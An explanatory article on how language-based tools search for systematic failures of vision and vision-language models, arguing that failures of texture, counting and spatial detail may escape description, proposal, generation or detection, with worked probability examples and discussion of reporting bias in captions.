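# Failures of vision models that language-based search cannot express or find

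## How language models are used to search for a vision model's failures

A vision model takes in images and returns information about them, such as a label, the position of an object or a sentence. An image-generating model turns a written prompt into a picture. Both kinds make mistakes, some of which recur on a recognisable kind of input, such as photographs taken in snow. Since about 2022, researchers have built tools that search for these recurring errors automatically. Many of these tools rely on a language model to describe possible errors. Other software turns the descriptions into test images, and the tool reports the result to the developer in a sentence.

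### Vision-language models, embeddings and CLIP

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. Vo (2026), in the textbook *From Pixels to Prompts*, divides a VLM into three parts. A visual encoder typically cuts the image into small patches (16 by 16 pixels, say) and turns them into lists of numbers, called visual features. A connector lets the language model use these features, and the language model produces the answer. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL models have this structure, and their connector compresses each two-by-two block of visual features into one unit before the language model receives it, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* that the encoder determines what visual information reaches the language model. Because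 the language model never receives the image itself, no later part can recover what the encoder has dropped.

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an image or a text in such a way that similar inputs get similar lists. Software usually measures the similarity of two embeddings u and v by the cosine of the angle between them, u·v / (|u||v|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

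CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder that map pictures and captions into a single embedding space. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. To cover a wide range of concepts, they looked for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries, a list that started with every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia. Each training step took a batch of 32,768 pairs, raised the cosine similarity between each image and its own text, and lowered it between each image and every other text in the batch. The resulting space therefore depends on what people write beside pictures. It places a photograph of a bicycle close to the words "a photo of a bicycle", so a program can search a set of images with a phrase.

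Many multimodal models use CLIP, and so do the tools that search for their failures, so a model and the tool testing it can share an encoder. The VLM LLaVA-1.5 takes its image encoder from CLIP (*Counting Circuits*, 2026), and *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023) described CLIP as the backbone of most leading multimodal models of the time. Qwen3-VL instead uses SigLIP-2.

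### Why developers look for patterns

The target model is the model whose failures a tool looks for. Developers can't do much about a single misread photograph, but a pattern of failures is more useful to them. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of driving systems that fail in unusual weather. Because engineers know about this pattern, they can deploy the systems cautiously and simulate more kinds of weather.

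An average error rate can also hide a pattern almost completely. *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning* (Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal, 2022) tested a standard image classifier on computer-generated pictures of flies. The classifier mislabeled 0.48% of them. When the prompt put the fly on a flower, the classifier mislabeled 4.11%, and the share it labeled as bees rose from 0.0014% to 0.72%, apparently because the flower counted as evidence for a bee.

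Gao and colleagues put the general idea in a formula. A topic t (a group of images that a human-understandable concept unites) is a bug when

E over images x from t [the target fails on x] ≫ E over all images x [the target fails on x],

that is, when the failure rate inside the group is far above the ordinary one. How far is a matter of convention. Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *LADDER*, ask for an error rate at least 10% above that of the whole class, while Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025), in *HiBug2*, ask for a performance score at least 0.2 below the model's overall score.

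Patterns also help with repair, though perhaps less than one would hope. When Chen and colleagues added about 500 images from the worst groups to the training data of a bear species classifier, its accuracy rose from 0.780 to 0.839. Adding the same number of randomly chosen images raised it to 0.817, so extra data of any kind would have produced more than half of the gain.

### One search from start to finish

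Suppose an engineer wants to know where a company's VLM fails when it reads road scenes from a car's camera.

The search begins with a proposer, the language model that suggests kinds of failure or writes questions and prompts meant to trigger them. It receives a short written description of the task and returns a phrase such as "misses cyclists at dusk". It can do this without having seen any images or any of the target's answers. Gao and colleagues' tool, AdaVision, comes close to working this way. It asks the language model GPT-3 to list conditions that would make, for instance, a stop sign hard to see, and a person then picks the suggestions worth testing.

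The next step is to find or generate images that match the phrase. A tool can use CLIP to embed a phrase such as "a cyclist on the road at dusk" and retrieve the nearest images from a large collection. AdaVision searches five billion images from the web. Another method is to give the phrase to an image generator, as Wiles and colleagues did. With either method, the wording determines which images the vision model is tested on.

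Some methods do not rely on phrases alone. After its first round, AdaVision mixes the embeddings of up to three images from the topic, preferably ones on which the target failed, into its search query. This pulls the search towards images that look like earlier failures, whatever the phrase mentions. In a comparison over 12 topics, it found more failures in 100 retrievals than searching with the phrase alone. *VLTest* (Duan and Lin, 2026) makes new test images by altering the numerical code of an existing one, without using a phrase.

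The target model receives each picture with a question, such as "Is there a cyclist ahead?", and answers in words, such as "No, the road is clear." An object detector in its place would return boxes around objects.

Next, a model called the checker takes the picture, the question and the answer, and marks the target's answer or image right or wrong. A checker that is itself a VLM often writes out its reasoning first, so it relies on language even though the mark itself isn't language. Some tools don't use a separate checker. In the fly experiment, the prompt specified a fly, so any other label counted as an error. This assumes that the generator really drew a fly.

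Checkers also make mistakes, and some designs allow for this. *FuzzingRL* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) has OpenAI's GPT-4o judge every case five times and accepts its verdict only when at least four of the five runs agree and the model reports high confidence. GPT-4o matched human annotators on 88.12% of the cases that met this standard. A person decides the remaining cases, where GPT-4o matched the annotators 61.14% of the time.

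Finally, a language model receives the marked cases and writes the report. If the vision model missed the cyclist in 46 of 200 dusk pictures and in 4% of daytime ones, the language model might write, "The model misses cyclists at dusk (23%, against 4% by day)." The engineer then collects dusk footage.

This is a language-mediated pipeline, meaning one that searches for failures automatically and uses words in at least one stage. In the road example, nearly every stage uses them.

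### How the tools differ

The main difference between tools is what the proposer has to go on.

A language model may have only its general knowledge to work from. In one part of HiBug2, GPT predicts which groups of images will cause errors without any information about the target model. Its predictions were fairly good, as performance on those groups fell by 18.4% in image classification, 27.2% in body pose estimation and 18.0% in object detection. *FailureAtlas* (2025) applies the idea to image generators on a large scale. It combines the name of an object with up to two attributes, which gives about 7.36 million combinations to search.

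A proposer can instead read errors that the tool has already collected and name what they share, as in MultiMon (Tong and colleagues). LADDER does this for classifiers. It averages the embeddings of the images that the classifier got right, subtracts the average for those it got wrong, and retrieves the sentences from captions or medical reports that lie closest to the difference. A language model reads those sentences, without seeing any images, and writes hypotheses about the errors. For chest X-rays, the sentences repeatedly mentioned chest tubes, and the classifier was indeed worse at detecting a collapsed lung in patients who had no tube.

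Wiles and colleagues caption the images that the model fails on, summarize the captions of a cluster in one description, and generate new images from that description to test whether the model fails on them too.

The newest variant trains a question-writing model against the target and rewards it when the target answers wrongly. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL* (Jain, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this method, as does FuzzingRL. After four rounds of FuzzingRL training, the target model's accuracy on the generated questions fell from 86.58% to 65.53%. The target was a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. FuzzingRL's questions all start from a list of 24 skills that people had named beforehand, such as colour, material and count.

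These variants also differ in when they introduce words. Chen and colleagues distinguish "slice-then-tag" methods, which cluster the failures in an embedding space and then look for a description, from "tag-then-slice" methods, which name attributes first and then group the images by them. Recent work has moved towards tag-then-slice methods.

### What words are good for

Researchers made that move partly because the clusters were hard to interpret. Descriptions added afterwards could be as unhelpful to a developer as "a photo of skiing at sandal", an example that Chen and colleagues take from the study of AdaVision. The groups that people found with AdaVision also had failure rates two to three times as high as those from Domino, a clustering method. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of words, since AdaVision also had people guiding it and a far larger pool of images, but it does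 suggest that people can work with a readable topic.

Using language also makes it easy to focus a search on a particular subject. Tong and colleagues focused theirs on self-driving partly by adding a request for relevant examples to the prompt. To focus a search that works only on embeddings, someone would first have to find images that represent the subject.

A description can also be used to produce new cases, which help show whether a tool has found a pattern or just a few accidental failures. Descriptions are easier to edit than clusters of embeddings. The first caption for the misread flies mentioned a blurred background, a fly in focus, a yellow flower and the colour green. Wiles and colleagues tested the sentences one at a time, dropped "yellow", and ended with "it is on a flower". They then found similar failures in real photographs from Google Image Search.

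These are good reasons, and they have influenced how papers define failures. Tong and colleagues define a systematic failure as a natural-language description of a pattern that generalises. *ProbeAgent* (2026), which tests AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps), not vision models, defines a failure-mode description as "a natural-language statement of a shared error". It counts only the failure modes that have such a description, so it leaves out any pattern that nobody can describe.

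The images of the 46 missed cyclists might really have shared a certain grain that the camera adds in low light, which an engineer could point to on a screen but would struggle to describe. In that case, "misses cyclists at dusk" would still be true and the engineer would still collect dusk footage, but the model might go on missing cyclists in tunnels, where the same grain appears. The pipeline would not have flagged the difference between dusk and the grain, because it started from the word "dusk".

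Because these stages rely on verbal descriptions, such tools may be better at finding failures that are easy to describe and common in text, and may miss errors of texture, fine geometry, counting and spatial detail.

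## Four ways a failure can escape: no description, no proposal, no example, no detection

The search could have missed the camera grain in the road example in four ways. There may be no phrase that describes the grain precisely enough to be useful. A phrase may exist, such as "speckle from a high sensor setting", but the proposer never generates it. The proposer may generate the phrase, but the image generator produces pictures without grain. Or the pictures may have the right grain and the target may miss the cyclist, but the checker misses it too and marks the answer correct.

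For short, these are no description, no proposal, no example and no detection. An engineer who reads only the final report can't tell them apart, because the grain is missing from the report in all four cases. But the remedies differ. Running the proposer for longer may help if it rarely produces the right phrase, but it won't help if the checker can't detect the problem. If no phrase describes the grain, the engineer needs a different way to search and a different kind of report.

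### What makes a failure expressible

Let F be the set of inputs on which the target fails, and D the set of inputs that fit a description d. Two fractions measure how well d matches the failures:

precision = |D ∩ F| / |D|, the share of inputs fitting d that fail;

recall = |D ∩ F| / |F|, the share of failing inputs that fit d.

In the road example, the vision model missed the cyclist in 46 of 200 dusk pictures. Suppose the test also contained 1,000 daytime pictures and the model failed on 40 of them (4%). Then "at dusk" has a precision of 23% and a recall of 46 out of 86, or 53%. Now suppose that 80 of the pictures, some from dusk and some from tunnels, have the camera grain, and that the model failed on 60 of those. Sorting by grain would give a precision of 75% and a recall of 70%, both higher than sorting by "at dusk".

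A useful description doesn't need high precision. "On a flower" was worth finding even though the classifier got most flies on flowers right, because it failed on them far more often than usual. Low recall isn't always a fault either, since a model usually fails for several unrelated reasons and one phrase can't cover them all. Measuring recall within one kind of failure makes more sense, if someone knows which inputs belong to it.

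In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) built the failures themselves. For their test, SpotCheck, they trained classifiers to detect whether a picture contains a square, and mislabeled certain kinds of picture in the training data. They then counted how many of these planted blindspots a search tool recovered. A tool gets credit for a blindspot when the groups it returns jointly cover enough of it, so "zebras with people" and "zebras without people" together would count as finding "zebras".

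They also point out that measuring precision requires looking at all the inputs that fit a description, including those the target model got right. Suppose the model correctly classifies 90% of pictures of zebras with people. A tool that returns only the other 10% would make it look as though the model failed on every such picture.

Even with careful measurement, a useless description can score perfectly. The six-word description "the images this model gets wrong" has 100% precision and recall for any model. But to find out whether a new photograph fits it, an engineer has to run the model and compare its answer with the correct one, so the description can't predict failures in advance. A list of the file names of all the failed test images is just as exact, but it doesn't cover any new photographs.

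A failure is expressible if a description in words, short enough to use, picks out the failing inputs with decent precision and recall without anyone running the target model. Expressibility comes in degrees, because "short enough" and "decent" leave room for choice. It also depends on the reader, since a photographer might have a word for the grain that the engineer lacks.

A failure can have a description even when a tool doesn't find one. In *Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested the clustering method of that name and found that its automatic descriptions gave the exact name of the failing group in 35% of settings. The groups did have names, so in the other settings the method failed to produce them, although it may sometimes have produced a near-synonym.

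Evidence of failures that have no description is harder to get, because the tests tend to contain only failures that can be described. Like Gao and colleagues, Plumb and colleagues count only groups of images that share a human-understandable concept, and every blindspot in SpotCheck is a combination of features such as "blue", "large" and "vertical stripes". This restriction is reasonable, because a random sample of misclassified images also has a high error rate, but nobody could act on it. Still, a tool could find every blindspot in SpotCheck and miss every failure that has no description.

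### The counting argument

One might try to prove that inexpressible failures exist by counting descriptions. At 8 bits per character, "misses cyclists at dusk" takes up 184 bits. The number of different descriptions of up to 200 bits is

2^0 + 2^1 + … + 2^200 = 2^201 − 1.

A set of 1,000 test images has 2^1000 subsets, since each image is either in a subset or out of it. Even if every description picked out a different subset, the descriptions would cover less than one in 2^799 of them, or less than one in 10^240. Allowing longer descriptions, of up to 100 characters, still keeps the share below one in 2^199.

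Most subsets of a set of 1,000 images have no short description. This follows from a standard result about Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string of bits. Any subset of the images can be written as a string of 1,000 bits, with a 1 for each image in the subset. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) proves that at least 2^n − 2^(n−c) + 1 strings of length n have a complexity of n − c or more, because fewer than 2^(n−c) programs are shorter than n − c bits and each outputs at most one string. With n = 1,000 and c = 10, more than 99.9% of subsets need a description of at least 990 bits, which is hardly shorter than the 1,000 bits needed to mark each image as in or out of the subset.

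Shared background knowledge doesn't change this. According to *Average-Case Complexity of Shellsort*, a paper on sorting, the same kind of count works for any fixed information y that the writer and reader share, such as a language, an encyclopedia or the images themselves. A given y makes a few subsets easy to describe and leaves nearly all the others as hard to describe as before. "The images this model gets wrong" is a short description of one of those few subsets only when y includes the model and the right answers.

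The argument is too broad, because it counts subsets that could not be systematic failures. *New Applications of the Incompressibility Method* points out that a string has no pattern if no shorter program can produce it, since any pattern would make such a program possible. If the failing images formed a subset like this, the failures would be unrelated accidents, and no method could predict the next one, with or without words. Systematic failures recur, so something about the inputs must cause them. The subsets that matter are therefore a tiny and very unrepresentative part of the 2^1000.

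*ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a tool for testing language models, builds this restriction into its definition of a failure mode. A failure mode is a subset of the failures found, but the tool searches only a limited class of subsets. In practice, it looks for dense regions in an embedding space.

Allowing inexact descriptions doesn't help much with arbitrary subsets. If a description may wrongly include or omit up to 100 of the 1,000 images, it covers at most 2^469 subsets. All descriptions of up to 200 bits together cover fewer than 2^670, which is less than one in 10^99 of all possible subsets. Rough descriptions are useful in practice because real failures have causes, and a phrase such as "at dusk" can track a cause fairly well.

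A failure with a cause often has a short description, but not necessarily in words. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) shows that if a program can list a family of at most 2^n items, each item has a complexity of at most n plus a constant, because its place in the list is enough to identify it. A 23-bit number can identify any of the combinations that FailureAtlas searches, and each combination also has an English phrase because the tool builds it from words. A family of a million kinds of camera noise would need only 20 bits per member (plus the program that lists them), but most of its members might have no phrase.

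The same goes for rules in an embedding space. "The similarity to this list of 768 numbers is above 0.3" is a precise description, and software can apply it to any new picture without running the target. At 16 bits per number, it takes about 12,300 bits, far less than marking each of a million images as failed or not. But an engineer couldn't make sense of it, and a language model would be very unlikely to suggest it. The counting argument therefore leaves open how many of the patterns that vision models fail on have a short rule but no usable phrase, a question only experiments can answer.

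### Pointing at what has no name

Philosophers of perception have argued about a similar gap since 1982, when Gareth Evans asked whether people really have "as many colour concepts as there are shades of colour" that they can tell apart, and thought they do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003) gives the example of a person who looks at two very similar colour chips, red27 and red29. She sees that they differ but, not being a colour expert, can only judge that both are red. Philosophers call this the fineness-of-grain argument. According to Kelly's *What Makes Perceptual Content Non-conceptual?*, Evans also held that concepts capture the content of even a simple photograph "only with some loss".

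John McDowell replied in 1994 that Evans had considered only general concepts, such as "red". A person can also say "that shade" while pointing at a chip, which expresses a concept exactly as fine-grained as the experience. The phrase needs a sample and a rule for what counts as the same shade. Ablondi's *Kelly and McDowell on Perceptual Content* quotes the rule McDowell suggests, which is that something has that shade if it is "indiscriminable in colour from the indicated sample".

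Kelly (2001), in *Demonstrative Concepts and Experience*, objected that someone who has a concept of a thing must be able to recognise it again later. In his example, a person choosing paint compares two chips, prefers one, drops them both, and can't remember which was which. The person could see the difference when the chips were side by side, but didn't keep a lasting concept of either shade. Others have answered that having a concept doesn't require this kind of memory, and philosophers still disagree.

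Much of this dispute is about what happens in a perceiver's mind, which an engineer needn't worry about. But it helps to work out what pointing would mean in a failure report. Memory is the easy part, because the report can include the failing images and the engineer can compare a new image with them at any time.

It's harder to convey what the images have in common. A picture of a missed cyclist might show the grain, but also dusk, a wet road and a red jacket, and "the model fails on pictures like that" could refer to any of them. Christopher Peacocke raised a related point against McDowell: "that shade", "that red" and "that scarlet" are different concepts, although all of them can pick out the same sample. *Notes to Nonconceptual Mental Content* (Bermúdez and Cahen, 2024) reports that McDowell changed his formula to "coloured thus" after such objections. The new formula still specifies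 colour, and for the camera grain the engineer may not know which word to use instead.

The engineer could help show the failure by putting a grainy picture in which the model misses the cyclist next to a nearly identical clean one in which it doesn't. Huang and colleagues use similar comparisons. From each cluster of a language model's failures, they take a few typical cases and some from the edge of the cluster, and pair each edge case with the most similar case that the model got right. A language model then writes a description based on this evidence, but the pairs could also go into a report on their own.

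The report would still need a rule for deciding whether a new picture counts as the same. Someone could judge by eye, measure the noise with a filter, or set a maximum distance in an embedding space. Any of these can go wrong. For instance, if the encoder behind the embeddings discards fine grain, grainy and clean pictures will lie close together and the distance rule will treat them alike.

In another passage that Ablondi quotes, McDowell accepted that people don't have all these concepts in advance and get each one when they need it. In a search for failures, someone therefore has to come across a failing image before anyone can point at it. Pointing can help to report a failure that has no name, but it can't help a proposer that has only general knowledge to work from.

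### Inexpressible or merely unlikely

A failure can have a good description that the proposer almost never suggests. Jain and colleagues found apparent cases of this when they compared their question-writing models with four methods that didn't use reinforcement learning. Their models produced questions about 11 skills that none of the other methods covered, such as detecting damage, comparing parts and seeing how connectors join. The target, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, got about half of these questions wrong.

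All 11 skills have short English names, which a language model supplied afterwards, so the other methods could have expressed these failures, though they were unlikely to. Some may even have appeared in those methods' results, since Jain and colleagues left out any skill with 20 or fewer questions. But the names don't show that every failure can be expressed, because the procedure labels each cluster of skills whether or not the label fits well.

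An invented example shows how much can go missing through low probabilities alone. Suppose that a proposer suggests a certain rare failure with probability 0.0005 per draw. The chance that it does so at least once in 1,000 draws is

1 − (1 − 0.0005)^1000 ≈ 0.39.

Suppose also that the image generator produces a real example only 30% of the time, and that the checker detects the error in 50% of those examples. The probability that a single draw produces a confirmed find is then 0.0005 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.000075, and the chance of at least one in 1,000 draws falls to about 7%. The table compares this with a common category of failure, also using invented numbers.

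| | Rare failure | Common failure |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a proposal, per draw | 0.0005 | 0.02 |
| Chance of a real example, once proposed | 30% | 90% |
| Chance of detection, once there is an example | 50% | 90% |
| Chance of a confirmed find, per draw | 0.000075 | 0.0162 |
| Chance of a confirmed find in 1,000 draws | 7% | over 99.9% |
| Draws needed for a 95% chance of a find | about 40,000 | about 180 |

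If a model had 20 common failures and 200 rare ones, the report would almost certainly list all 20 common ones and, on average, about 14 of the rare ones. It would look thorough but omit about 186 failures, all of which could have simple English descriptions.

The calculation treats draws as independent. That's reasonable for a proposer that samples at random, but less so for a checker. Suppose that, instead of catching half of the examples, the checker is equally likely to always catch this kind of error or never catch it. After 1,000 draws, the chance of a find is still about 7%. After 40,000, it's just under 50%, compared with 95% if the draws were independent, and further draws will never bring it above 50%. If a short run finds nothing, an engineer can't tell whether the checker always misses this kind of error or the run was just unlucky.

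Once someone has found a failure by other means, they can check whether it was inexpressible or just unlikely to be proposed by trying to write a hint for the proposer's prompt, such as "consider sensor noise". A hint should make the tool find an unlikely failure much more often, but nobody can write one for an inexpressible failure.

### The argument in three premises

The case against language-mediated search can now take the form of an argument.

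1. The search confirms a failure only if the failure has a usable description, the proposer proposes it, a later stage produces an example, and the checker detects the error.
2. Some real failures don't meet at least one of these conditions.
3. No later stage restores what an earlier stage has lost.

Therefore, the search leaves out some real failures, and running its later stages won't bring them back.

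This conclusion is modest, since almost any testing method misses something. The more interesting claim is that the missed failures mainly involve texture, fine geometry, counting and spatial detail. Premise 2 would support that claim only if it included measurements of which failures are missed and how often.

Premise 1 would gain support if researchers could trace each failure in a tool's reports to a proposal that described it, and would lose support if a confirmed failure had no such proposal. Such a failure could easily turn up, because pictures retrieved for "dusk" may contain the grain by accident, and a person sorting through the failures may notice it. AdaVision allows such accidents when it mixes the embeddings of failed images into its search queries. The premise is most plausible for tools that go from a phrase to an image to a verdict and make no further use of the failed images.

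A good test of premise 2 would plant failures, as Plumb and colleagues did, but include some that have no common name. If the named and nameless failures were equally frequent and severe, a lower discovery rate for the nameless ones would support the premise. Equal rates would suggest that a missing description isn't much of an obstacle. Failures could still be missed at the other stages, so researchers would also need to measure how often a proposer names a known failure, how often the generated images show it, and how often the checker catches it.

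In Jain and colleagues' study, human annotators agreed with the evaluation model, Gemini 3 Flash, on 75% of 1,200 verdicts about whether the target had failed. The other 25% could include many missed failures, although some may be false alarms.

Premise 3 is the weakest of the three. It's plausible for a search that runs only once, but many newer tools run in a loop, where each round's results shape the next round's proposals. *VisionPsy-Nano* (2026) describes such a loop for small VLMs. It started with a catalogue of hypotheses about the model's weaknesses, based on an analysis of its errors and on common failures in models of that size. In each round, a teacher model received an image, a reference question with its answer, and the current catalogue, and wrote new questions aimed at known weak spots. Over successive rounds, the loop rewrote every original hypothesis. It also found failures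 in categories that none of them covered, such as refusals and gibberish arithmetic, so it could fill gaps in the original catalogue.

The new categories all had names, so they are evidence about unlikely proposals and not about failures without a description. A loop also depends on its checker. In the method that Jain and colleagues use, the reward for a question is

R = a · (variety) · V · (1 − C) − b · (1 − V),

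where a and b are fixed weights and "variety" measures how much the question differs from earlier ones. V is 1 if the checker considers the question valid, and C is 1 if it considers the target's answer correct. When the checker mistakes a wrong answer for a right one, C is 1 and a valid question earns nothing. Training then gives the question-writing model no reason to ask that kind of question again, and its questions may drift towards errors that the checker can see.

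## How text frequency shapes the failures a language model proposes

A language model gets most of its general knowledge from text, so the failures it proposes depend on what people write about. People don't write about things in proportion to how often they occur. If hardly anyone mentions camera grain, the model is unlikely to propose it.

### Reporting bias

*Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) calls this mismatch between text and the world reporting bias. Programs that collect general knowledge by reading usually treat a claim as more reliable the more often it appears. To show why that's risky, Gordon and Van Durme looked up phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" occurred 2.8 million times and "breathed" only 0.7 million. "Was late" was about 15 times as common as "was on time". Phrases such as "my eyes" were nearly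 400 times as common as phrases such as "my spleen", although almost everyone has both.

They explain the bias partly with the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, that speakers should give as much information as the listener needs and no more. People mention that a pencil is blue but rarely that it is yellow, because listeners expect yellow pencils. People also write about what interests them. Per mile travelled in the United States in 2006, motorcycles crashed about 650 times as often as planes, but plane crashes came up more than twice as often in the text. People may leave out even an unusual fact if it seems trivial, such as a scratch on someone's left bicep, and they probably leave out camera grain for the same reason.

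### What people leave out of captions

In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) apply Grice's reasoning to pictures. They predict that people who write captions will usually leave out position, number, negation and time.

Someone who sees a cat to the left of a dog will probably write "a cat and a dog". "Left of" would give one animal undue importance, and it could mean the viewer's left or the dog's. "Six cats" takes more effort than "a group of cats" because somebody has to count them, and few readers care about the exact number. Nobody writes "there are no parrots" under a picture of cats. Someone captioning a picture of a boy throwing a ball won't add that the ball will fall, because that's obvious.

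To test the prediction, they searched COCO, a set of captioned photographs, and the training text of OpenCLIP (an open version of CLIP, trained on a web collection called LAION), LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo. Their keywords were "on top of", "under", "left of" and "right of" for position, the numbers from two to ten, "not" and "n't" for negation, and "before" and "after" for time. Many hits were irrelevant, such as "jeans under $25", so they also read 100 hits for each type in each collection and counted how many described something visible in the picture. The table gives their estimated true rates as percentages, with the keyword rates in brackets.

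| Text | Position | Number | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B (captions from the web) | 0.1 (0.3) | 1.7 (8.8) | 0.1 (0.8) | 0.2 (0.9) |
| COCO (captions by crowdworkers) | 3.7 (3.7) | 10.4 (10.8) | 0.1 (0.2) | 0.1 (0.2) |
| LLaVA-1.5 training data | 4.7 (5.8) | 6.0 (12.4) | 1.4 (5.2) | 0.6 (1.7) |
| Molmo training data | 2.2 (3.3) | 16.8 (28.8) | 3.2 (6.0) | 0.3 (2.9) |

For comparison, the word "black" alone occurs in 3.2% of LAION captions.

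These are rough estimates. The 1.7% figure for number in LAION implies that about 19 of the 100 hits were genuine, and with such a small sample the true rate could easily be anywhere from 1.1% to 2.4%. The position figure covers only four phrases and leaves out "behind" and "next to". Even rare content can appear in many captions, since 0.1% of roughly two billion is about two million.

The OpenCLIP models do badly on most of what their training captions rarely mention. Six versions scored between 26% and 31% when choosing among four positions for an object, where guessing would give 25%. They scored 52% to 59% on "before" and "after", where guessing would give 50%. On negation they scored 12% to 16%, worse than the 25% expected from guessing, apparently because they ignore the word "not" and pick the caption whose other words fit the picture. They did best on counting, the least rare of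 the four in LAION, scoring 23% to 64% where guessing would give 11%.

More of the same training doesn't seem to help much. Kamath and colleagues compared 32 OpenCLIP models that differed in size, number of training captions (80 million to 2 billion) and length of training. Performance on position and time didn't improve with scale, and the error on negation stayed at about 87%. Counting improved, but so slowly that matching people would take several orders of magnitude more computing power. Adding translated captions from other languages didn't help either. These results may not apply to models with different training data. Qwen2-VL, for instance, scored 98.3% on the same position test.

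In the most informative experiment, annotators captioned the same 100 photographs under four sets of instructions. Under COCO's instructions, 8% of captions described position, 23% number, 2% negation and 2% time. COCO's instructions don't ask for any of these, and under instructions that asked for all four, the figures were 14%, 39%, 52% and 44%. Length alone didn't have this effect. When annotators had to write at least 50 words under COCO's instructions, they mentioned position and number roughly twice as often but wrote nothing about negation or time.

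People have words for number and position and use them when asked, so language can express failures of counting and position. A hint should be enough to get a language model to propose them.

### Finding failures in pairs of captions

MultiMon, which Tong and colleagues built in 2023, shows how much a tool can get from captions and the limits of using them. It relies on what they call erroneous agreement. If a model gives the same output for two inputs with different meanings, at least one output must be wrong.

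MultiMon compares every pair of sentences in a collection and keeps those that CLIP's text encoder embeds very similarly but that a second text model, DistilRoBERTa, embeds with a cosine similarity below 0.7. "The cat chases the dog" and "the dog chases the cat" would be such a pair. This search takes little computation because it generates no images. COCO's captions yielded 2.1 million pairs, and SNLI, a collection of sentences for testing logical inference, yielded about 34,000.

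GPT-4 then reads the 150 pairs that CLIP embeds most similarly and describes the patterns it finds. It writes new pairs from each description (82 in the main test), and MultiMon counts how many have a CLIP similarity above 0.88. Tong and colleagues chose this threshold because, when they labelled images by hand, about 65% of pairs near that value produced a wrong image.

GPT-4 named 14 failures from the two collections. The share of new pairs above the threshold was 100% for negation, 98.7% for quantifiers such as "few" and "many", 96.2% for time, 91.5% for both who does what to whom and the presence or absence of an object, 89.6% for spatial relations and 86.6% for subtle differences in meaning. It was lower for number (72.0%), near-synonyms (65.9%), intensity (62.5%), a person's age or gender (62.2%), actions and states (41.5%), attributes such as colour (35.3%) and words with two meanings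 (1.2%). The failures mostly carried over to generated images. In a blind comparison using four image generators, 80% of MultiMon's pairs led to at least one wrong image, compared with 20.5% of pairs from a version that started with random captions.

All four things that people tend to leave out of captions are on this list, so a tool built on captions doesn't necessarily miss them. This is probably because MultiMon ranks pairs by how badly CLIP confuses them, regardless of how common they are in the collection. Rare wording produces fewer pairs, but CLIP has also trained on fewer examples of it, so those pairs may rank high.

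The choice of collection still affected which failures the language models proposed, but not in the way frequency alone would predict. They proposed time as a failure only when given pairs from COCO, and number only when given pairs from SNLI. Yet COCO's annotators were told not to describe the past or future, and about a tenth of their captions mention a number. This may be partly because MultiMon's "time" includes verb forms ("opening a present" and "about to open a present"), which a search for "before" and "after" misses.

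Pairing makes rare features rarer. If a fraction p of N captions mentions a feature, it appears in both captions of about (pN)²/2 pairs, or p² of all pairs. A feature in 10% of captions is therefore shared by 1% of pairs, while a feature in 0.1% of captions is shared by one pair in a million. In a collection the size of COCO's, one in a million is still about 190,000 pairs to search.

If p is zero, no caption mentions the difference, so no such pairs exist, however large the collection is. For example, two photographs that differ only in camera grain may both have the caption "a cyclist at dusk". The sentences are identical, so DistilRoBERTa finds no difference in meaning and MultiMon drops the pair. MultiMon tests text encoders rather than images, so this isn't really a criticism of it, but any tool that gets its information about images only from captions has the same limit.

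Tong and colleagues also asked GPT-4 for failures of an embedding model without giving it the pairs. From general knowledge alone, it named only two of the 14: words with two meanings, and subtle differences. New pairs for these passed the threshold 4.9% and 53.7% of the time, an average of 29.3%. GPT-4 didn't name negation, number or position. It had also named words with two meanings when it was given the pairs, although hardly any of the resulting new pairs confused CLIP. It may have drawn that idea from general knowledge and kept it despite the evidence.

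The experiment suggests that looking at real failures matters a great deal. But it used one language model from 2023 and a prompt about a text encoder, so it doesn't show what a current model would propose for a VLM.

### Rare in captions, common in papers

People leave counts and positions out of captions, but language models probably still propose failures of counting and position. A current language model asked about the weaknesses of VLMs will very likely name miscounting and confusing left with right early on, because researchers write about these failures so often. Jain and colleagues mention counting and spatial reasoning in the first sentence of their abstract. *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists twelve failure modes, picked by hand while reading wrong answers, including counting and spatial relations.

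Gordon and Van Durme expected something like this, since they hypothesized that reporting bias varies by genre. Grice's maxim explains why captions and papers differ here. Readers don't need to know that there are six cats in a picture, so a caption can leave the number out. But most people would expect an expensive model to manage such a trivial count, which makes its failure worth reporting in a paper.

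Two different frequencies therefore matter, at different points in a search. A proposer with only general knowledge depends mostly on what people have written about AI failures, while CLIP, and any tool that gets its evidence from captions, depends on how often something appears in captions. Both can affect the same search. For example, if the proposer suggests that the target confuses left and right, the tool might use CLIP to find pictures of "a cup to the left of a plate". The OpenCLIP models perform close to chance on this distinction, so the results may well include about as many cups on the right, and the search might miss the failure even though the proposer suggested it.

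A language model is least likely to propose failures that are rare in both kinds of writing. A new failure is always rare in the second kind, because researchers can't discuss it until someone has found it. Counting became a standard example of a vision model failure only after people had built tests for it.

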